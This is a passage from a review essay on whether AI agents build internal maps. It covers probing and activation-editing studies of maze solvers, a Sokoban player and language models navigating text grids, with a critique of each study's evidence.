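Agents favoured patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows, and these two factors had the strongest effects. They also tended to avoid patches where they had met more predators or had already eaten more, and slightly preferred patches where their estimate of their own position had been less accurate. Distance to water made no detectable difference.

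These preferences are sensible, and most are statistically very clear, but together they explain little of the agents' behaviour. From the reported fit, the formula gave the correct answer a typical probability of about 53%, compared with 50% by chance. The agents may have used information that the formula left out. For example, the listed factors did not include distance from the agent, and a recently visited patch is often nearby.

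Another problem is that the definition of a choice would count an agent that wandered into a patch by accident and ate there as having chosen it 50 steps earlier. A patch with more cows would also appear more often in the data, even if the agent had no preference for it, because it offers more chances to eat. The direct trips to distant patches make pure wandering unlikely, but they don't show that the agent had weighed the alternatives. An experimenter could test this by adding predators to one of two equally distant patches during a visit and checking whether the agent avoided it later.

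### Position comes before shortcuts

A sighted agent can also develop a spatial code without being trained to output its position. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning*, trained small recurrent networks to find an invisible goal in one fixed maze. The agent sensed the distance and colour of the walls along twelve sight lines. A pink wall blocked a shortcut, and the researchers removed it on a set proportion of runs.

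The units in the recurrent layer soon became active at consistent places in the maze, and this pattern settled before the agents learned to use the shortcut reliably. All the agents learned the longer route quickly. Those that found the shortcut open on 10% of training runs used it about half the time by the end, while those that found it open on at least 30% almost always used it. A consistent code for position was evidently not enough for the agents to use the shortcut well.

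Liu and Borisyuk define survey knowledge, their term for something like a cognitive map, as knowledge that lets a navigator plan new routes. Their agents had practised the shortcut during training, so taking it is not evidence of such knowledge. They also found that the network's overall activity depended more on the path the agent was taking than on its current location. They interpret this activity as representing a planned path. Such a representation need not be a map of the maze, because a network can represent the route it is on without representing the routes it has rejected.

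### Explorers learn a better-organised maze

Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, tested how much exploration, like the forager's early loops, matters for what an agent learns. They kept the network and the maze the same and changed only how the agent behaved while it learned. The maze was a branching tree of 127 junctions and endpoints, with a reward at one endpoint. The network learned to predict where each move would lead and whether there would be a reward.

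In exploratory mode, the agent favoured moves that it expected to reduce its uncertainty. In reward-driven mode, it followed a table of values towards the expected reward. At each exploratory step, it switched to reward-driven mode with probability p, and it stayed in that mode until it reached the reward. It then had to explore for at least seven steps.

Agents with p set to zero learned the connections best but kept no preference for the reward. Agents reached the reward fastest when p was between about 0.025 and 0.05. When p was much higher, they often failed to learn where the reward was, because they followed an incomplete table of values and saw too little of the maze to correct it.

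The researchers then looked at the pattern of activity with which the network predicted each move. They used three measures, averaged over 30 networks for each value of p:

- **Depth:** whether the activity changed in a consistent order as the agent moved deeper into the maze or back towards the entrance.
- **Direction:** whether moves inward and moves outward produced separate groups of activity patterns.
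- **Smoothness:** the total distance the activity travelled during a stretch of the walk, divided by the straight-line distance between its start and end. If the activity takes two steps of length 5 and ends 6 from where it began, the ratio is 10/6, or about 1.67. A perfectly straight path scores 1.

Exploratory agents did better on all three. Because the researchers set the agents' behaviour themselves, this is good evidence that exploration caused the difference. The result also fits the successor representation, whose table of expected visits stops reflecting open doors the agent never uses.

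Better-organised activity doesn't necessarily mean a better map. The network received its current place and its next move as inputs, so it never had to work out where it was, and the move alone usually revealed whether it was going inwards or outwards. Counting steps from the entrance could produce the right order of depth without distinguishing the branches. The maze is also a tree, with only one route between any two places, so it has no detours or shortcuts that could test the representation. In reward-driven mode, the program planned over a separate record of the connections the agent had observed, so the experiment doesn't show that better-organised activity helps an agent find its way.

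Shilova and colleagues also trained the same network on the recorded paths of thirsty mice in a real maze of this shape, using a separate copy for each mouse. Copies trained on mice that had spread their visits more widely developed better-organised activity. The researchers describe this as an association, since they did not control how the mice behaved. They had no brain recordings, so the result shows what a network could learn from each mouse's experience, which may be quite different from what the mouse learned.

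### Does a partial map count?

The small area covered by the robot's memory should not disqualify it as a map, since a map can cover a single room. It matters more whether the memory stores the layout, how long the layout stays there, and whether the agent can use it to choose a route that it could not have chosen from its current view.

The robot's memory contains some information about walls and free space, but there is only weak evidence that this information remains after the robot has driven on. The forager remembers for much longer and can return to places far out of sight, but the evidence concerns positions and patches rather than what lies between them. Either agent might have both kinds of knowledge, but neither study shows that it does. Both would probably have a cognitive map under Gallistel's broad definition, but neither study shows one in the narrower sense drawn from O'Keefe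 and Nadel.

It seems most useful to call the robot's memory a local map and state its range. A local map lets a robot steer round a table leg that has just passed out of view. It does not help the robot choose between two corridors that meet the same hall 20 metres away, which is where tunnel vision causes problems. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that planning may not be something an agent simply has or lacks, and the same is probably true of maps. But if a report of an "internal map" leaves out that its range is only a few metres, readers may expect detours and shortcuts that the agent can't make.

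In the later *Kinaema* (2025), Sarıyıldız and colleagues built a recurrent memory with a much larger capacity, and their agent could navigate to goals it had seen before the current task began. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) gives a legged robot a memory built as a grid. At each step the network updates only the cells around the robot's estimated position, so new observations don't overwrite what it stored about distant places. An extra training target makes the network reconstruct the maze's layout from this memory, so a probe that found the layout there would only confirm that the training had worked. A more useful experiment would alter a few distant cells to close off a corridor in the memory but not in the maze, then check whether the robot takes another route.

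## Changing the goal or plan inside a maze solver and a Sokoban player

Researchers have edited the internal activity of two simulated agents, one that looks for cheese in mazes and one that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They changed the goal in the first and the planned route in the second, and the agents often followed the new goal or route. But both see the whole maze or board at every step, so neither has to build a map from partial views.

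### Readable but not used

A probe can perfectly read a fact from a network that doesn't use it. Suppose one layer of a network consists of two numbers, p and q, and p always equals the agent's position. If the next layer multiplies p by zero, the agent's moves depend only on q. A probe trained to find the position will still read it from p every time. Changing p would show that the network doesn't use it, because the agent's moves would stay the same.

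Real networks are rarely this clear-cut, but they often encode information they don't need. A picture of a maze shows where the agent is, so a network that compresses the picture will probably preserve the agent's position whether or not that information is useful. Even information the network uses may not be enough for good navigation.

LeWorldModel, published by Maes and colleagues in 2026, has an encoder that turns each picture of an environment into 192 numbers and a predictor that estimates how those numbers will change after an action. A planner uses the predictor to test many sequences of actions and refines the most promising ones. In the simplest test, a dot has to reach goals in two rooms joined by a door. A linear probe recovered the dot's position from the 192 numbers almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.996. Yet the planner reached only about 87% of the goals, while comparable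 methods reached 97% to 100%.

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt the system and got a correlation of 0.9988. The position became readable after one pass through the training data and stayed readable even in versions whose predictor never learned to predict properly. In those versions, the predictor had to predict five frames ahead but received only one of the five actions, so the movement implied by its input was typically wrong by about 26 units, when the dot usually moved about 13. A probe of the encoder could not have revealed this fault.

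The comparison with rival methods needs some care because the result depends heavily on the test. Singh found that the original weights reached 84% of goals 25 frames ahead, with 50 steps allowed, but only 14% of goals 100 frames ahead, with 150 steps allowed. Singh's corrected version reached 94% on the easier setting. Both tests of the original weights used the same encoder, and its record of position was equally readable in each, so these two scores show more clearly than the comparison with rivals that a nearly perfect probe score was a poor guide to how well the planner would navigate. The planner may well have used that record even so.

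### A maze solver that sometimes ignores the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a network uses the goal location it encodes. The network, which another group had already trained, has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and either moves one square or stays put. It keeps no memory between steps.

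The network trained on 100,000 mazes, with the cheese always in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 runs in mazes where the routes to the two places split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs.

A formula based on three distances correctly predicted whether the agent would go for the cheese in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent was more likely to go for it when the cheese was near the top right corner, few steps from the fork, or close to the fork in a straight line. The last effect is odd for an agent with a good map, because being close doesn't make the walk any shorter if the cheese is behind a wall. The researchers were less confident about this effect than about that of the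 number of steps, but it suggests that seeing the cheese nearby attracts the agent.

### Finding the goal signal and moving it

About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly lines up with the picture of the maze. When the researchers moved the cheese around a maze, the positive numbers in 11 of these channels moved with it.

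A channel that is active where the cheese is might only detect the cheese, so the researchers tested how the channels affect the agent's moves. They replaced the values in all 11 channels with values recorded in a different maze. If the channels affect the agent only through the cheese's location, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. In 200 mazes, the swap changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was somewhere else.

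A control experiment gave a weaker result. This time the researchers measured the average change in the agent's move probabilities over all open squares in 30 mazes.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location made a difference only for the cheese channels, as expected, but the difference was small. The cheese channels also had a larger effect than random channels when the cheese was in the same place, so they probably carry some other information too. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the results are weaker than their hypothesis predicts. But an average over every square may understate the effect, because at many squares the best move is the same wherever the cheese is.

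One edit changed just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers. The researchers picked a place in the maze and set the matching point in one of the cheese channels to a large positive value. The agent often went to that place and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this over whole mazes, they took the shortest path from the start to each square and averaged the probabilities of the moves along it. The average was a geometric mean,

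P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t)

where πᵢ is the probability that the agent makes the i-th move of the path and t is the number of moves. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, their product is 0.219 and the score is 0.68. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares with no cheese, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

These scores are useful mainly for comparing methods and places, because they are not success rates. An agent that scored 0.695 on a ten-step path would walk it without a wrong move only about 3% of the time, although it could still arrive after a mistake. The edits raised the chance of reaching a square wherever it was, but they worked less well in larger mazes and for squares farther from the path from the start to the top right corner. When the researchers copied in channels from a maze with cheese at the bottom right,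 the agent usually went to the top right anyway.

Moving the cheese itself redirected the agent better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. The researchers also recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference as the agent moved. In most of the mazes they show, the agent then behaved as if the cheese were hidden. The same subtraction worked in a different maze only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original place. This suggests that the subtracted activity marks a location in the picture rather than a general desire for cheese.

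### Why a movable goal is not yet a map

The edit is unlikely to work by pushing the agent directly into a particular move, which is one objection to experiments like this. It marks a distant place, and the right first move towards that place depends on the walls. The same edit may require a step up in one maze and a step to the right in another. When the edit works, the rest of the network must be combining the marked place with information about the maze.

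This is good evidence that the agent uses an encoded goal location, like the experiment in which DeepMind's agent went to the wrong place after researchers swapped its goal code. A map also has to include the layout, which the researchers didn't edit here. The network may work out the route from the picture again at every step, much as a person can solve a printed maze with a pencil without remembering it afterwards.

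The mazes also have no loops, so there is only one route between any two squares. The agent therefore could not have shown that it can choose between routes or find a detour. Sokoban often has several routes, and choosing the wrong one can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

### The Sokoban player

In Sokoban, the player has to push boxes onto marked targets but can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes and four targets. At each step, the agent receives the exact contents of every square. After training, it solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen.

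The agent is model-free, so it has no built-in model of the game and no search program. Its network, a design Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, has three recurrent layers. Each layer has a memory of 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network updates these memories three times before each move, and the researchers call each update a tick.

Guez and colleagues (2019) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) reported that agents of this type solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps before starting. This suggests that they use the extra steps to plan. But extra time could help a network in other ways, so Bush and colleagues looked for a plan in the network's memory.

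They trained two sets of linear probes. One set predicted whether the agent would step onto a given square again and, if so, in which direction it would be moving. The other predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square again and, if so, in which direction. Each probe had five possible answers (up, down, left, right and never). The simplest probes used only the 32 numbers for that square.

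A probe that always answered "never" would be right for about four squares in five, because the agent doesn't use most of the board again. The researchers therefore scored the probes by macro F1. For each answer, F1 combines the share of the probe's answers that are right with the share of the true cases it finds, and macro F1 is the average over the five answers. Always answering "never" would score only about 0.18. These are the scores for the middle layer:

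| What the probe reads | Agent's moves | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Board contents, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Board contents, 3 by 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Memory, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Memory, 3 by 3 squares | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The memory for a single square predicted what would later happen there much better than the contents of the nine squares around it did. The network must therefore have brought in information from elsewhere on the board. Adding the memory for neighbouring squares helped only a little, so the network seems to store each square's part of the plan mostly in that square's own memory.

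The researchers also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". They trained probes on a whole layer of memory to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead, but these did only slightly better than probes that read the board. The agent seems to store its plan as directions tied to squares on the board rather than as a list.

### How the plan forms and changes

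When the researchers drew the probes' outputs as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew over successive ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often in several places at once. The researchers compare this to bidirectional search, which builds a route from both ends until the two parts meet.

Some plans changed before the agent acted on them. In one level, the first arrows took a box down a short corridor. Pushing the box in there would have shut the agent out and made the level impossible to solve. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaced those arrows. In other levels, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, then one route switched to another target.

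These examples come from levels designed to make the plans easy to see, so they don't show how often such changes happen. Two broader measurements support them. In 1,000 runs, the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, and the decoded plans became more accurate over the 15 ticks those steps contained. They also built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor with another box at its far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. A search that worked backward from the far end would also take longer in longer corridors.

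The researchers also changed the walls during some levels. When they added a wall across a planned route, the plan changed to go around it in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three of five examples. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching for better ones. An agent can therefore plan detours around new walls but still miss new shortcuts, even when it can see the whole board.

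Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave AI research agents the same question and the same trained network without showing them the original paper. On average, the agents rediscovered 8.33 of 11 findings. They were better at finding readable plans than at changing them, and they did not find the two-way search. This mildly supports the probing results, but it is not an independent check because Stephen Chung co-wrote both papers. The two-way search is probably the least secure finding, because the direct evidence for it is a set of examples.

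### Making the agent take the long way round

To find out whether the agent follows the decoded plan, Bush and colleagues edited it. A linear probe learns a list of 32 weights, w, for each of its five answers. Adding the weights for an answer to the memory g of a square,

g′ = g + w

makes the network's activity look more as it does when that answer is true. The researchers could thus write "never" or "up" on a particular square without retraining the network.

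The researchers used 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which a box could travel to its target by a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the shorter option. The researchers edited the agent's internal state to mark the squares of the short route "never" and put an arrow at the start of the long one. They repeated the "never" edit at every step, and the arrow edit until the agent or box had started along the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level using the long route. For comparison, they added random numbers of about the same size in the same places. The table gives the percentage of successes.

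| Layer edited | Agent's path | Agent's path, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The real edits worked much more often, but the random ones still worked surprisingly often. Each average for random edits covers five sets of random numbers, and for the agent's path the results varied greatly between sets. The reported spread implies that, in every layer, at least one set made the agent take the long path in more than half of the levels. Any disturbance to the squares on the short path may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. The best evidence is therefore the edit to the box's route in the third layer, where random numbers almost never worked.

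Leaving out the "never" edits lowered the success rate, especially for the agent's own path. So it was easier to keep the agent off the short path than to draw it onto the long one. Very strong edits also worked less well, probably because they pushed the network's activity far outside its normal range.

A further experiment deals better with the objection that the edits only disrupt the agent or push it into a move. It used another 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor, and the agent solved none of them without extra time. The researchers then wrote an arrow at the corridor entrance, as if the agent were going to walk in. With this edit in the second layer, the agent solved a large share of the levels.

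Random damage would be unlikely to make an agent better at a puzzle. The agent also had to push a box out of the way before it could follow the arrow into the corridor. The network evidently computed an earlier move that suited the later one, as it should if it uses the arrows to plan.

### Does a plan amount to a map?

A plan records where the agent or a box will go, while a map also records where they could go. The edits to the Sokoban player changed the plan, but it is unclear whether they changed anything like a map. The answer "never" is correct for every wall and for every open square that the agent will not use again. When the researchers wrote "never" on the short path, the network may have treated the path as closed or only dropped it from the plan. The agent would take the long way in both cases.

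An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by first finding how the network encodes walls, separately from how it encodes plans. Adding a wall to the network's memory but not to the board should make the agent walk around an open square, and removing a wall only from memory should make it try to walk through a real one. This would be difficult because the network receives the true board again at every tick and might correct the edit immediately.

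Bush and colleagues suggest that the memory works as an implicit model of the game, since the network uses it to predict what a push will do. That seems fair, because a network that changes its plan when two boxes are heading for one target must in some way represent that a target holds only one box. But this is mostly knowledge of the rules, which are the same in every level, while the layout of a particular level comes from the input.

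The design also gives the network a frame of reference fixed to the board, because every square has its own place in the memory. The cheese network has a similar advantage because its channels line up with the picture. Neither network has to recognise a place it has returned to or work out how two partial views fit together, but Wijmans and colleagues' blind agent had to discover the walls for itself.

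### Restoring a memory built from partial views

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, edited the memory of an agent that sees only the 3 by 3 area around it in a maze. The maze is a grid of 10 by 10 squares, about 30% of them blocked. The agent travels repeatedly from the same start to the same goal. Each time it arrives, the program puts it back at the start but leaves its memory intact, so it can use what it learned on earlier trips.

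The agent usually explored for about 250 steps before it settled on a good route. After that, its memory went through nearly the same cycle of activity on every trip. Li and colleagues saved the memory from this stage and gave it to the agent at the start of a new run. Most often, the agent then needed only about 50 steps to settle. Wijmans and colleagues needed a second agent to receive the memory, but Li and colleagues could give it back to the same network because their agent had practised making repeated trips.

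They then tested which parts of the memory produced the gain. They used canonical correlation analysis to find the combinations of hidden-state numbers that varied most closely with the shape and position of the agent's path. When they kept these combinations and randomised the rest of the memory, the agent still settled in about 50 steps. When they randomised only these combinations, it again took about 250 steps.

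The second result indicates that the agent uses the part of its memory that reflects its path. The result doesn't look like general damage, which would probably have made the agent slower than one starting with no memory. It is stronger evidence than reading the path with a probe, and it comes from an agent that had to piece its knowledge together from small views.

However, the researchers selected that part of the memory because it matched a path, and the agent always made the same trip. It may have stored only the route, as the blind agent may have done. Starting the agent from a different square with the same memory would help show whether it had also stored the rest of the maze.

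## A language model walking through grid worlds

The maze solver and the Sokoban player each learned only their own game, whereas a large language model learns mainly from written text. It can act as a navigation agent if a program describes the surroundings to it and carries out the moves it writes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had such a model navigate to a goal in grids made of text symbols. They could read a rough map from its internal activity, but changing that activity in any one layer never changed the model's move.

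### The task

The model was GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights OpenAI has made public. At each step the prompt showed the whole grid, with a symbol for the agent, the goal, each wall and each open square. The model reasoned briefly in writing and then answered up, down, left or right. A program then made the move and showed the new grid. Each square was exactly one token, the unit of text that a language model processes.

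The grids had 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares a side. Wall density ranged from 0, an open floor, to 1, a maze without loops. For each of the 30 combinations of size and density, the researchers made 10 grids and ran the model 10 times on each. Their main score was the share of moves that lay on a shortest path to the goal.

| Squares a side | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal moves | 97.3% | 95.2% | 84.1% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

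| Wall density | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal moves | 100% | 94.5% | 88.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% | 66.6% |

Small differences in this score matter on a long walk. If each move independently had a 97.3% chance of being optimal, ten in a row would be optimal 76% of the time, compared with 9% if the chance were 78.7%.

The researchers also reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, exchanged their rows and columns, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy or success across 300 pairs of grids. The model therefore has no strong tendency to head for a particular corner, unlike the cheese-seeking network. But each altered grid appeared in full in the prompt, so the model could treat it as a new problem. The swap therefore does not show that the model used one stored layout for both directions.

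When the researchers put a useless key in a grid with no door, the model still collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

### A blurred map

To look for a map, Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activity in three layers, just before it began to reason and just before it answered. They trained a probe to predict what a square contained from this activity and the square's coordinates. Applying the probe to every square produced a map.

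A nonlinear probe, a small network with 1,024 hidden units, identified up to 75.7% of squares correctly, in the 11 by 11 grids. A linear probe managed 39.1%, and the researchers concluded that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. However, their linear probe could hardly have succeeded. Its score for "goal" at the square (x, y) has the form

w · h + ux + vy + b

where h is the model's activity and the other letters are numbers fixed by training. Within one grid, w · h is the same for every square, so it cancels out when the probe compares two of them. The probe would rank the squares in the same order in every grid, wherever the goal was. A separate linear probe for each square would have been a fairer test.

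The nonlinear score also needs a baseline. If the outer wall counts towards a grid's size, as in the prompt's example, 40 of the 121 squares in an 11 by 11 grid are always wall, so a probe could get a third of the squares right from their coordinates alone. The researchers did not compare their probe with one fitted to an untrained network.

The probe's recall, the share of true squares it found, was high, at 72% to 100% for the agent and 83% to 99% for the goal. Its precision, the share of its labels that were right, was low because it gave the same label to nearby squares. For example, a probe that marks the goal and all eight squares around it has a recall of 100% and a precision of 11%. The square the probe rated most likely was on average less than two steps from the true one, even in the largest grids.

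The probe was worse at finding walls, which weakens the claim that the model has a map. The positions of the agent and the goal give the direction to the goal, but the walls determine which routes are possible. The model might still store the layout in a form that this probe misses. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* describes a network trained on Sudoku that represented the board by rows, columns and boxes instead of cell by cell. A model could similarly store a maze as corridors and junctions.

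After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of a decoder for the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from representing the surroundings to representing the immediate choice. This is plausible, since a copy of the grid is of little use once the model has chosen a move.

### Whether the model uses the map

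Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map and 86.9% were optimal on the true grid, so the true grid predicted its moves better. But of the moves that were suboptimal on the true grid, an average of 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers infer that many mistakes come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

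That figure is hard to interpret without a control. In a fairly open grid, two of the four moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so a wrong move will often match a map on which the goal has shifted slightly. Shifting the agent and goal at random by similar distances would show how many matches to expect by chance.

The researchers also tried activation patching, which copies activity from a run on one input into a run on another. They paired 7 by 7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal, chosen so that no move was right in both. They copied the activity for the whole grid, for the changed squares only, or at the points where the probes had read the map. The model's move never changed in 456 runs with one layer patched, but it did change when they patched every layer at once, either at the grid's tokens or just before the answer. In 144 control runs where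 the same move was right in both grids, patching did not change the move.

Arghal and colleagues think the information is spread over many layers. The tokens that follow the grid can pick up the goal's position at several layers, so a change at one layer leaves other copies intact. If so, the model may use a map that is too widely distributed for a narrow edit to alter.

The model may also choose its moves without using the decoded map. It can read the grid from the prompt at any point, so the blurred copy that the probe finds could be a by-product. If the reasoning text stayed in place during patching, the model could also have read its chosen move from that text.

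The successful patches do not establish whether the model uses an internal map. Copying every layer's activity for the whole grid is almost the same as putting a different grid in the prompt, and copying every layer just before the answer comes close to copying the answer. The edits to the taxi-route transformer were much more specific. A better test would block the model from attending to the grid after the point where the probe reads the map. If the model still chose well, that would show that the information remaining in its activity was enough to guide its choices.

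The later paper *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the idea that a model can contain a decodable map without being guided by it. It tested GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen models on 5 by 5 grids where the agent saw only the four adjacent squares, and the prompt kept a record of the squares already seen. A linear probe decoded this partial map very accurately. This adds to the doubt about the earlier claim of nonlinear encoding, although these grids were smaller.

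Luo and colleagues trained another linear probe to rank the four moves by the distance to the goal that would remain after each. In 37.5% of states, GPT-OSS-20B chose a worse move even though the probe ranked the best one first. The reverse, in which the model chose the best move but the probe did not rank it first, occurred in less than 2% of states for all three models. However, the probe was trained on the right answers for 1,200 maps, so it may have done part of the comparison between moves itself.

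Pushing the models' activity in the direction found by the probe had little consistent effect on their choices. The researchers then measured how the activity changes when marking a square as blocked alters the distances to the goal, and added that change instead. This influenced the choices more reliably, especially in later layers, so the best direction for reading a fact from a network is evidently not always the best one for changing what the network does.

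### Transformers trained only on mazes

Researchers have had more success editing the layout in small transformers trained only on mazes. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) described each maze as a list of connected squares in random order, followed by the start and the target. The network had to write out the path. Because of the random order, neighbouring parts of the maze may be far apart in the text, so the network has to connect them.

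The best network, with about 9.6 million parameters, wrote exactly the right path for 82.4% of new 6 by 6 mazes. It reached the target in 99.2% of mazes, but only 84.0% of its paths stayed on open connections. At least 15% of its paths therefore reached the target by going through a wall.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues fitted a separate linear probe for each possible wall. Each probe read the activity at the same token, the marker that opens the path, and together the probes reconstructed the maze with more than 90% accuracy. Some of that accuracy was easy to achieve because the outer walls never change. A smaller network trained on mazes without forks developed no clear linear map, so a network can learn to follow corridors without one. In the larger network, the map became readable at about the time its performance improved, but the researchers did not test whether the network used the map.

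Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, tested this on two networks named Stan and Terry, each with about 19 million parameters. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry 94.3%. In the first layer of each network, some parts combined information about two connected squares at the semicolon that followed them in the list.

The researchers separated this activity into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activity from a few components at a time. Terry had one feature for each connection, while Stan combined a feature for that connection with a general one for the semicolon. They could then add a connection to the network's activity without adding it to the prompt. In one example, Terry's new path ran through an opening that existed only in the edited activity.

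They ran 200 such tests for each connection. Adding a connection generally worked better than removing one. With Stan, adding one succeeded in 35% of cases, and removing one never succeeded. But the removal tests used mazes with an extra connection, which made the prompts longer than those Stan had trained on, and Stan could not solve longer prompts. Its failures on these tests are therefore little evidence about its map.

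This is close to the experiment missing from the Sokoban study, because it changes the layout itself and not only the goal or the plan. The network then found a route that suited the altered maze. But the edit acted just after the first layer, on a map the network had built from a complete description. The experiment shows how a network uses a layout it has been given, but not whether it could discover one by moving around.

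### The same maze in two formats

An internal map of a maze should not depend much on how the maze is described. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, tested this with four language models on 50 mazes of each size from 5 by 5 to 9 by 9. They presented each maze either as a list of connections or as a grid of characters. The table gives the percentage of correct paths when the models were told to reason step by step and given no worked examples.

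| Model | 5 by 5, list | 5 by 5, grid | 7 by 7, list | 7 by 7, grid | 9 by 9, list | 9 by 9, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86 | 34 | 80 | 16 | 42 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 | 26 | 60 | 8 | 24 | 14 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 74 | 30 | 40 | 14 | 24 | 10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 30 | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 12 |

Three of the four models did much better with the list. Li and colleagues conclude that the models use methods tied to a particular format and lack a robust spatial model. But the experiment measures two skills together, extracting a layout from rows of characters and using it, and a model could be bad at only the first. GPT-OSS-20B chose mostly optimal moves from character grids, although it received an updated grid at every step and did not have to write a whole path at once.

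The scoring also counted a path as correct only if it exactly matched the stored solution. Because the mazes contained loops, an equally short alternative could count as an error. This may lower all the scores, but it doesn't obviously explain the gap between formats.

In *MazeEval*, Einarsson (2025) found that the largest mazes models could solve were much smaller in Icelandic than in English. A maze has the same layout in either language, so at least part of the difficulty must come from converting between the words and the layout.

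### When the model sees only part of the grid

In the main experiment by Arghal and colleagues, and in all these maze tests, the prompt gives the model the complete layout and its own position. Like the cheese-seeking network and the Sokoban player, the model never has to piece a layout together from partial views. Following a given map takes skill, but it doesn't show whether the model would learn the layout by moving through it.

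Arghal and colleagues tried hiding squares until the agent came near them, but abandoned this setup because the models did badly. GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls, retraced its steps and went into dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a frontier model when they tested it, avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. Its reasoning was mostly about its current position and rarely took earlier moves into account. The researchers give no success rates, so it is hard to tell how serious the problem was.

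More recent results suggest this description is partly out of date. Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026), in *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, tested nine models on three grids of 19 by 21 squares, where the agent saw only the 5 by 5 area around it at each step. Models trained to reason, including GPT-5, reliably reached the goal in all three. Their paths were longer than the shortest possible, but any explorer without the full layout will take some wrong turns. The models also had a generous limit of 400 moves for routes that needed about 25.

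However, Sandfuchs and colleagues gave the models a lot of help. At every step, the program supplied the agent's exact position and redrew the map with everything seen so far. The program therefore built the map, and the model only had to read it and decide where to look next. The researchers kept older maps out of the prompt because longer histories had led to confusion and looping.

A harder test would make the model keep its own record of the layout. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) objects that existing tests of world models are often effectively fully observable, or do not require an agent to keep a lasting record of its surroundings that it can consult later. On a personal blog, derekjames (2026) reports in *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5* that Claude Opus 5 finished a text adventure with ten rooms, three keys and a rotating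 room. This informal result is encouraging, but one small game does not test how the model handles a large layout.

Language models also do worse when they have to explore for themselves. In Stanford's Theory of Space tests, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% on a world shown in images when it was given the views, and 46.0% when it had to choose where to look. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell less, from 60.5% to 57.3%. Simple scripted explorers covered the space in about 9 steps, while the models took 14 or more and still formed less accurate maps.

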